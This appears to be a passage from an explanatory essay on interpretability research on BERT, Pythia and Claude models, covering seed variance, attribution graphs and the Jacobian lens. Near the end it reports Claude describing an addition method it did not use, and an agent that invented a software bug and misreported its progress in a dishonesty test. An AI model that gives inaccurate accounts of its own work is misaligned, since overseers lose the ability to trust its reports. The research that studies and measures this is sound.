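| – relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| – passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

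On ordinary items, any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time, and their scores on those items gave no indication of how they would differ on HANS. The BERT in the original HANS experiment got none of the swapped items right. With another seed, the experiment could have produced a score of 66% and a much more favourable conclusion about whether BERT can tell subjects from objects in this task. Every run got at least 93% right on the matching items where the shortcut works, so the run that scored 55% on word overlap wasn't guessing.

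The failure on passives, by contrast, is a dependable finding about this pretrained BERT and this training set, because all 100 copies share it.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the training data about equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. This is plausible because MultiNLI contains so few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut that handling them correctly barely improves the training score. A later analysis by Juneja and colleagues supports the idea. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the copies that did relatively well on word overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low error separated by higher error.

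Some differences between runs come from chance in which items the test includes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. With unlimited test items, it would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore account for about 7% of the variance in BERT-base and 86% in BERT-large. Chance in the test items can't explain the spread on HANS, which has about 1,000 items of each kind.

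### Twenty-five BERTs from scratch

All 100 copies shared the same pretraining. Sellam and colleagues varied that too by pretraining 25 base-sized BERTs with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

The original BERT falls within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks, but it beats all of them at detecting duplicate questions and does worse than all of them at answering questions about passages. The copy of BERT that researchers have studied most may thus be slightly unusual. This may be due to differences in the training setup rather than chance, since the new models trained for two million steps instead of one million, on a more recent copy of the text.

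Pretraining also affects results on HANS. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, two copies of the same pretrained BERT agreed on 88.3% of the items where the shortcuts fail, while copies of different pretrained BERTs agreed on 81.9%. On ordinary items, agreement was 93.6% and 90.1%, respectively.

An average score across several models and a limited set of test items is uncertain because other seeds or other items might have given a different result. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from both sources together. Here is an invented example with three models and four items, where 1 marks a correct answer.

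| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The overall average is 0.75. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw three models at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Suppose this gives model 2 twice and model 3 once.
2. Draw four items in the same way, for instance A, C, C and D.
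3. Average the results of the drawn models on the drawn items. Model 2 scores 0.5 each time and model 3 scores 1, so the average is 0.67.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the 1,000 averages shows how far the original 0.75 might be from the true value.

When a treatment is applied to the same pretrained models, researchers use the same draws for the treated and untreated versions and record the difference each time. The *p*-value is the share of draws in which the difference is opposite to the expected direction. If the treated models come from new pretraining runs, researchers draw the two sets of models separately. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent would make the result look too certain, because answers from the same model or to the same item are correlated.

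### When the bias depends on the run

Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in coreference systems. They trained small classifiers on the frozen vectors of each BERT and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between a system's preference for "he" or "she" and the actual share of men and women in the occupation. Accuracy was roughly 63% for every BERT, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Much more of this spread came from pretraining than from training the classifiers.

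The treatment was 50,000 more steps of pretraining on text with randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns. It lowered the average bias from 0.423 to 0.261 (*p* = 0.001). But bias in individual treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so someone comparing one treated BERT with a different untreated one could easily have concluded that the treatment had no effect or made the bias worse.

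Two untreated BERTs, seeds 0 and 1, differed by 0.203, which is more than the average effect of the treatment. The *p*-value for this difference was 0.009, which is probably too small because Sellam and colleagues chose seed 1 for the test after noticing that it looked different.

They also pretrained 25 BERTs from scratch on the altered text. Bias was lower again, but whether the improvement looked reliable depended on which sources of random variation they accounted for.

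| Chance allowed for | Change in bias | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The test with seeds covers only these 60 occupations, but a general claim about gender bias has to hold for other occupations too. Training more models would not remove the uncertainty about whether it does, but testing more occupations could reduce it.

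### Fifty runs of a generative model

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of generative models, making ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly stable across runs. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of the largest size, with a spike in training loss and a sudden drop in performance.

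Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular answers, where chance agreement is 25%, this would mean two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. A statement such as "this model knows the answer to question 12" may therefore be false for another run, even if both runs have the same average score.

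Scores on gender-bias tests also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to poor tests than to real differences in bias. They may well be right about CrowS-Pairs, which has faulty sentence pairs, but the experiment with 25 BERTs suggests that pretraining runs can really differ in bias.

They also trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, and measured code length as well as accuracy. The curves over training were almost the same at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Any two curves that start low, rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The result supports the claim that models of different sizes learn these properties at similar times, but not that they represent them in the same way.

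### Watching a structure form

Researchers who save copies of a model during training can see which internal structures appear before which abilities. They can also interfere with a structure before the model depends on it, which is impossible in a finished model.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did both with BERT. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues measured how many links of a sentence's parse tree they could recover from these heads. In three runs with different seeds, this score stayed low and then rose abruptly, while the prediction loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs, began to climb shortly afterwards.

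The order suggests that syntactic attention helps BERT learn grammar, but a third factor could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training loss:

*L* = *L*_mask + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *L*_mask is the usual masked-prediction loss, *j* runs over the words that depend on word *i* in the parse tree, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

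| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Average on GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising it throughout training prevented the sudden rise and lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words, but that probably doesn't explain the lower BLiMP accuracy, because the rewarded model predicted words even less well and lost no accuracy on BLiMP.

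Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. That conclusion is too strong, because the penalised model still got 67% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar.

A brief penalty slightly improved prediction, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which emerges at around 6,000 steps if the penalty remains. Once BERT had adopted that strategy, lifting the penalty no longer brought back the sudden rise in syntactic attention. Lifting it during the switch produced the worst models.

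### A working part or a leftover?

Naomi Saphra, one of Chen's co-authors, has criticised probing studies that examine a single finished model and ignore its training history. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* develops the objection with two ideas from evolutionary biology. A structure in a trained model may be a by-product that never had a function, or it may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have served a purpose only earlier in training.

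A leftover from training can look essential in an erasure experiment. Suppose that early in training one attention head learns to add 3 to the score for "go", and that a later head learns to subtract 3 because the early one keeps causing errors. Removing only the later head would make BERT choose the wrong verb, so a researcher might conclude that this head handles agreement, even though removing both heads would change nothing.

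Researchers had some reason to suspect that syntactic attention was such a leftover, because its strength didn't correlate with the models' capabilities across pretraining seeds. The penalty experiment makes it unlikely that syntactic attention is purely a by-product, but doesn't settle whether the finished model still relies on it, since a structure could help BERT learn grammar and then play no part in its answers. To find out, researchers would need to intervene both during training and afterwards.

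Researchers might also be able to detect trouble from a run's training history. In the two unstable Pythia runs, statistics of the weights became abnormal well before the scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing time.

### Removing a construction from the training text

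Researchers can also change a model's training text. In controlled rearing, they train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with a chosen construction removed, then compare what the two have learned. This addresses a problem with tests of finished models, whose training text may have included the test sentences or very similar ones.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their training text had 100 million words, closer to what a person might hear. They found 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They removed these phrases, added other text to keep the total length the same, and trained small left-to-right models with three seeds per condition.

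In the test, a model has to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score corrects for length and for how common the words are:

score(*C*) = (1/|*C*|) log [P_model(*C* | preceding words) / P_frequency(*C*)]

where |*C*| is the length of the phrase and P_frequency is its probability based on word frequencies alone.

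Models trained on the full text got about 70% of the items right, and those that had never seen the construction got 47%. Random scoring would get 20% right, because each item has five versions and the correct one must score highest. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though the same correct phrase is in all of them. The 47% is far above either figure, and models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

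The search may have missed a few phrases, but a further experiment suggests these are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers replaced every phrase they had found with one in an impossible word order, "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text got only 37% right on the impossible order, despite its many examples in the training text. They got about 43% right on the real order, which they had not been trained on, apart from any phrases the search missed. Something else in English evidently helps models learn the real construction.

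Misra and Mahowald looked for that support by also removing related constructions from the training text. When they removed sentences that treat a plural measure as singular, such as "a few days is all we need", the unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not explain the drop. Models also generalised better when they had seen the construction with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns than when they had seen a few examples repeatedly.

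This is good evidence that a network can learn a rare pattern from more common ones, but it doesn't show that large models learn it that way. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 83% on the same test, though with a slightly different scoring method, and its training data may simply have contained far more examples of the construction.

### From BERT to larger generative models

Findings about grammatical behaviour have carried over best. Futrell and Mahowald show that GPT-2 gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in all but a few cases, and they cite similar results for other networks. The ability to make a verb agree with a distant subject is therefore not unique to BERT or to masked prediction.

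The broad findings about representations also hold for other models. Probes can read parts of speech from generative models, and Belrose and colleagues' erasure experiment indicates that LLaMA uses this information. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the Pythia models go through learning phases at about the same points in training as BERT-like models.

Findings about where in a network something happens carry over to other models much less well. Layer 11 of BERT has no obvious counterpart in a network with several times as many layers, and left-to-right models have to pass information along a sentence differently from BERT. Vig and colleagues found gender bias concentrated in a few attention heads of GPT-2, but could not establish the same for BERT.

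BERT's failures are also a poor guide to other models, because they often reflect its size, its training text or a particular fine-tuning run. The lessons about method from research on BERT have lasted longer. The survey by Barez and colleagues, which is largely about newer models, still devotes sections to control tasks and amnesic probing. It also lists instability across seeds as a weakness of sparse autoencoders, so the features researchers find in a large model may depend on the autoencoder's training run as well as the model's.

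Little is known about how much large models vary from run to run. The largest model in the Pythia runs has 410 million weights, less than four times as many as BERT base. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 design from different seeds, but they did not release the copies they saved during training. Training a leading commercial model 25 times would be far too expensive.

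Comparing models from different developers is an easier check, though it mixes the effects of seed, design and training data. Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in models from three developers, so that finding is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The amount varied widely between models, but with only one model from each developer, we can't tell how much of that variation is due to the seed.

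## What would it be to understand a language model as a biologist understands an organism?

Training a language model is simple to describe. BERT's training consisted of little more than predicting masked words for a million steps. But the resulting network is so complicated that, after hundreds of studies, researchers still can't fully explain how it picks a verb. Natural selection is also simple to describe, but it has produced organs that nobody designed. With no blueprint to consult, biologists have to observe organisms, dissect them and experiment on them. Several groups of researchers have proposed studying neural networks in the same way.

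### Behaviour first

In 2019, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called "machine behaviour" in the journal *Nature*. They took ethology, the study of animal behaviour, as their example, and adapted four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. For BERT's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, the questions would be roughly these:

- Mechanism: what inside the network produces the right verb form?
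- Development: how does the ability arise during training?
- Function: what is it good for, including for the people who build and use the model?
- Evolution: which earlier models and human choices led to a network with this ability?

Most research on BERT concerns mechanism, while experiments with checkpoints saved during training and with altered training texts concern development. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted researchers to study machines in their normal surroundings, where people and machines influence each other. Tests on isolated sentences leave out this mutual influence.

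Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that researchers need to catalogue what models do before they can explain how the models do it. They imagine a "Newformer", a model that outperforms every Transformer but has no attention and is too expensive for anyone to train again. Methods that rely on attention would probably be useless for studying it. Similarly, when Transformers replaced recurrent networks, techniques for visualising the older networks' internal gates could not be applied to the new models, which had no such gates. Researchers could still study the Newformer's behaviour, for example by testing whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does.

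Researchers can also use a model's behaviour to decide where to look inside it. For example, noticing that Transformers often copy material from earlier in a text led researchers to find attention heads that do the copying. They then found "induction heads", which continue more abstract patterns and appear to help models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour *B* as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, for instance whether the text will get stuck in a loop. If *M* is the output, the rule's explanatory value is the uncertainty it removes, H(*M*) − H(*M*|*B*). By this measure alone, the best explanation of a model without randomness would be the model itself, since it predicts its own output perfectly. They therefore also count the length of the rule, |*C*(*B*)|, and look for the rule that minimises

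|*C*(*B*)| + α H(*M*|*B*)

where α sets how much the unexplained part matters. Suppose a rule takes 500 bits to write down and removes 2 bits of uncertainty per output. With α = 1,000 it saves 2,000 bits, so it is worth having.

Research on BERT supports their advice, since findings about its grammatical behaviour have carried over to newer models better than findings about its particular layers. But we can't use a catalogue of behaviour to distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

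### Features and the replacement model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) start with the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells.

A network has no obvious equivalent of cells. Its neurons are a poor candidate because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey and colleagues instead use units called features, which stay inactive on most text and often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

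Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the replacement model that supplies these features. Its main component, a cross-layer transcoder, is a second network that learns to imitate the small networks that follow attention in each layer. If *a*ₖ lists how active the features at layer *k* are, the imitation of layer *l*'s output is

*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ

where the *D*s are learned matrices and *k* runs from the first layer to layer *l*. Training brings *ŷ*ₗ close to the real output while keeping most features at zero. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

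The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add error terms for each prompt. If a number in the original model is 5 and the features produce 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The researchers also keep the attention weights that the original model computed for that prompt. The corrected model then gives the same output as the original, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence of the features' quality.

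With the attention weights fixed, a feature's direct contribution to another feature is its activity multiplied by a constant. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and the constant linking it to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 3 to the "say Austin" feature. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows. The researchers remove points and arrows that have little influence on the answer, then manually group features with similar meanings.

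### Two steps to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It could also have memorised a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other skips the "Texas" step. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting their activity to a negative multiple of its normal value.

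| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens and "say a capital" hardly changes; Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the best evidence for the two steps, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin" but few would make it output "Sacramento". The researchers took the "California" features from a separate prompt about Oakland, and these evidently worked in place of the "Texas" features. Replacements that weren't US states worked too, though some needed a stronger intervention.

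The changes in other features are weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects there have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. But even the swap to California doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

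Claude writes one token at a time, but it can apparently represent possible rhymes before it starts a line. In one experiment, it continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two.

These features might have predicted the rhyme without influencing it, so the researchers intervened on them. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude end the line with "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like", which introduced the comparison. Changing the features had an effect only at the line break. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

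Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, which seems fair if planning only means representing a later word and choosing earlier ones to fit it. The experiment with 25 poems shows that Claude can write towards a word that researchers supply. It is less clear how often Claude writes towards a word it has chosen itself, because they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the 30 million features may not have included the right one.

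Another experiment compared how Claude added two numbers with how it said it had added them. To add 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned in training both to add and to write plausible explanations of addition, but nothing forced those explanations to match the method it used.

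### What the microscope misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They call the examples "existence proofs", meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a particular case without establishing how common it is.

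The method also can't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because it takes the attention weights from the original model. In the study of opposites, Claude used many of the same features whether it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. But the step from "small" to "large" seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, so the graph doesn't show it directly.

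These gaps limit what an inspection could prove about safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would find it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, since the success rate on ordinary prompts may differ from the success rate at finding dangerous mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude, without using numbers, that finding no problem should change anyone's mind only modestly.

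### Information a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps with less compute in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in the model's vectors that tend to make it output a particular word, immediately or later.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector *h* at layer *l* would alter the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones. The table of these effects is a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix *J*ₗ, and then calculate

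lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

Here *W* is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly *h* disposes the model to produce it. Averaging over prompts shows what a vector tends to do in general rather than in one sentence.

The main experiment uses questions with an unspoken step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" ranked high, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If *V* contains the directions for the two words, the new vector is

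*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*V*⁺*h*) − *V*⁺*h*)

where *V*⁺*h* gives the strength of each word and σ swaps the two numbers. A vector with strengths of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" ends up with 0.5 and 3, and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

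The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

In another test directly relevant to probing, Gurnee and colleagues took an unspoken concept such as China, averaged the vectors from prompts that implied it, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into what they call its J-space component, which is made up of a few word directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer to match the new concept.

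| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as expected (%) |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60 |
| The J-space component | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 6 |

Most of what a probe could detect about the concept therefore had little effect on these answers unless it first influenced the J-space.

Whether the model uses the J-space also depends on the task. In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever question it was asked. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude used the same decodable information in some tasks and not in others, so a claim such as "BERT uses grammatical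 number" is incomplete unless it names the task.

Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected the model's ability to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Anthropic's summary of the study also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. That is true of the study's multiple-choice questions, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the removal lowered its score well below that of the smaller Haiku.

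Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The researchers claim that the two function similarly and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The comparison has some support, since the same swap from France to China could change the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents. But in a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled.

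The lens is designed to find directions that make the model output words, so some of the connection with output follows from the method. The connection with silent reasoning follows less directly and is more informative. The basic lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly unintelligible. *J-Space*, an outside explainer from Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models.

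### Would these methods explain a chip?

Biologists can't check their account of a brain against a complete design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied common neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip whose design is completely known. They simulated the chip while it ran three video games, so they could record everything and do any experiment they liked.

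In one experiment, modelled on studies of brain damage, the researchers disabled transistors one at a time and found some that the chip needed for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. A transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and only one of the games happened to depend on these in the test. Someone who knew nothing about computers might mistakenly call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods detected real signals, including the chip's clock, but none recovered the organisation an engineer would describe, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and circuits that decode instructions. The researchers already had complete data on the chip, so collecting more would not have helped.

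Feature labels carry a similar risk. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph usually responds to Texas law and government, which has little to do with its role in that question. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active in sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, but also in astronomical tables and in journal citations, where the model had to work out a year from a volume number. A researcher who had seen only the citations might have labelled it a "journal feature".

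Attribution graphs go further than disabling one transistor at a time, because researchers can use them to propose a chain of steps and predict what a replacement will do. The chip is an imperfect comparison because engineers gave it separate units on purpose, and training may not produce anything so tidy in a language model. But this makes the result more worrying, since the methods failed on a system that had a clear organisation to find.

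### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. The scanner measures so many places that some signals will match the situations by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with a BERT whose weights were random. The researchers averaged the network's vectors over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns of variation that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found many with *p* below 0.05. Anyone testing 200 patterns should expect about ten such correlations by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove such results.

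A probe on the same network also predicted the opinions better than chance, as probes on untrained networks often do. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem. The paper reviews other studies that found apparently meaningful features in random Transformers, and circuits and causal explanations for random networks. Finding features that people can label is therefore not enough to show that training has produced a mechanism.

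The first remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. Suppose a probe gets 80% right on the trained model, and researchers repeat the analysis on *B* random ones. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least 80%) / (*B* + 1)

If 20 random networks all score lower than the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also test the narrower question of which part of the training matters by randomising a single layer, rotating its vectors or using a partly trained copy.

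"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" treats these controls as only a start, because several incompatible explanations may fit even a trained network equally well. Suppose two attention heads each carry the information that the subject is singular, and either is enough to make the verb agree. If we keep only the first head and remove everything else that might do its job, the verb is still correct, so the first head seems to explain the agreement. The same experiment with the second head suggests that the second explains it. Removing one head at a time suggests that neither matters. We have to remove them both separately and together to see that either one is enough.

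The proposed framework treats an explanation *e* as a simpler model that should answer a stated set of questions about the network. Its error is

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart the answers are. Researchers should say which questions they chose and which kinds of explanation they allowed, estimate the uncertainty, and report all the explanations that do equally well instead of picking one. In the example, asking what happens when researchers remove each head on its own rules out the two simple accounts, since the verb stays right both times. Asking what happens when they remove both heads rules out the idea that neither matters.

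The Dallas experiments withstand the basic salmon objection fairly well, because a random network wouldn't answer "Austin" and would be very unlikely to answer "Sacramento" after a swap. The objection about competing explanations is harder to dismiss. Lindsey and colleagues report several mechanisms working in parallel on nearly every prompt they investigated, so a simplified graph may be one of several accounts that predict the same results.

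### Easier than animals, and different from them

A language model is in some ways an ideal subject. Researchers can record every number in it, return it to exactly the same state and repeat an experiment as often as they want. They can run the same model on the same question with and without "Texas" and see the effect in that one case. Doctors have to compare groups of patients, because a patient can't both take and not take a drug at the same moment. Researchers can also build a random network as a control, whereas nobody can grow a mouse with a randomly wired brain and an otherwise normal body.

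Holtzman and colleagues point out that these advantages depend on access. Companies have changed and withdrawn commercial models without releasing them. To repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders would need its internal vectors, which Anthropic has not published.

The analogy is weaker than the titles suggest. Biologists can see the boundaries of cells, while Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. What counts as a feature depends partly on the network they train to find it. Training also differs from evolution because it adjusts one network's weights towards a goal that its developers have written down, whereas natural selection works through the survival and reproduction of many individuals. We know exactly what BERT was trained to do, but biologists can rarely be as exact about what an organ was selected for.

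Biologists also benefit from common descent. What they learn about one fruit fly usually holds for the next, and related species have inherited corresponding organs. Two models trained separately inherit no parts from a common ancestor, even if training leads them to similar solutions. A species also lasts long enough for generations of researchers to study it, while researchers who study language models may soon move on to newer ones. The Dallas study came out five months after the model it describes, and the same company's study of unspoken concepts, 16 months later, used newer models.

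### Complete or useful?

Biologists can understand digestion without tracing every molecule, but it is unclear whether a similarly partial account would be enough for a language model. Barez and colleagues call the search for a complete account of a model's mechanisms "ambitious interpretability" and distinguish it from a "pragmatic" approach that judges methods by how well they do on practical tasks.

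The main argument for completeness is that it would provide guarantees. Someone who has explained 95% of a model's behaviour can't rule out that the other 5% contains the deception they were looking for. With a correct account of the mechanism, researchers could also predict what the model will do in untested situations. Some supporters hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" replies that the evidence has to single out that algorithm before anyone can claim to have found it, though it doesn't reject this view.

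However, a person may not be able to understand a complete account. BERT's public weights already determine everything it does, but people want a shorter description, and there may not be one. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the complexity behind even simple answers. Only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully, and people can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once.

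Partial understanding can be useful, as it often is in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Gurnee and colleagues provide an example from language models. They reasoned that if a model's silent reasoning uses words it could say, teaching it to discuss honesty when asked might change what it does when nobody asks. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections based on ethical principles.

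They then tested it, without asking for any reflection, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement and made the untrained model more deceptive. The first test is small and another language model did the scoring, but a very incomplete theory of the model led to a training method that seems to work.

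The same theory would not support a guarantee. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without involving the J-space, just as Claude continued a Spanish passage after they had replaced "Spanish" with "French". A developer can check whether a training method has reduced dishonesty by measuring the model's answers, even if nobody fully understands why it worked. The developer would also have to know which parts of the model the method misses before concluding that no harmful mechanism remains.
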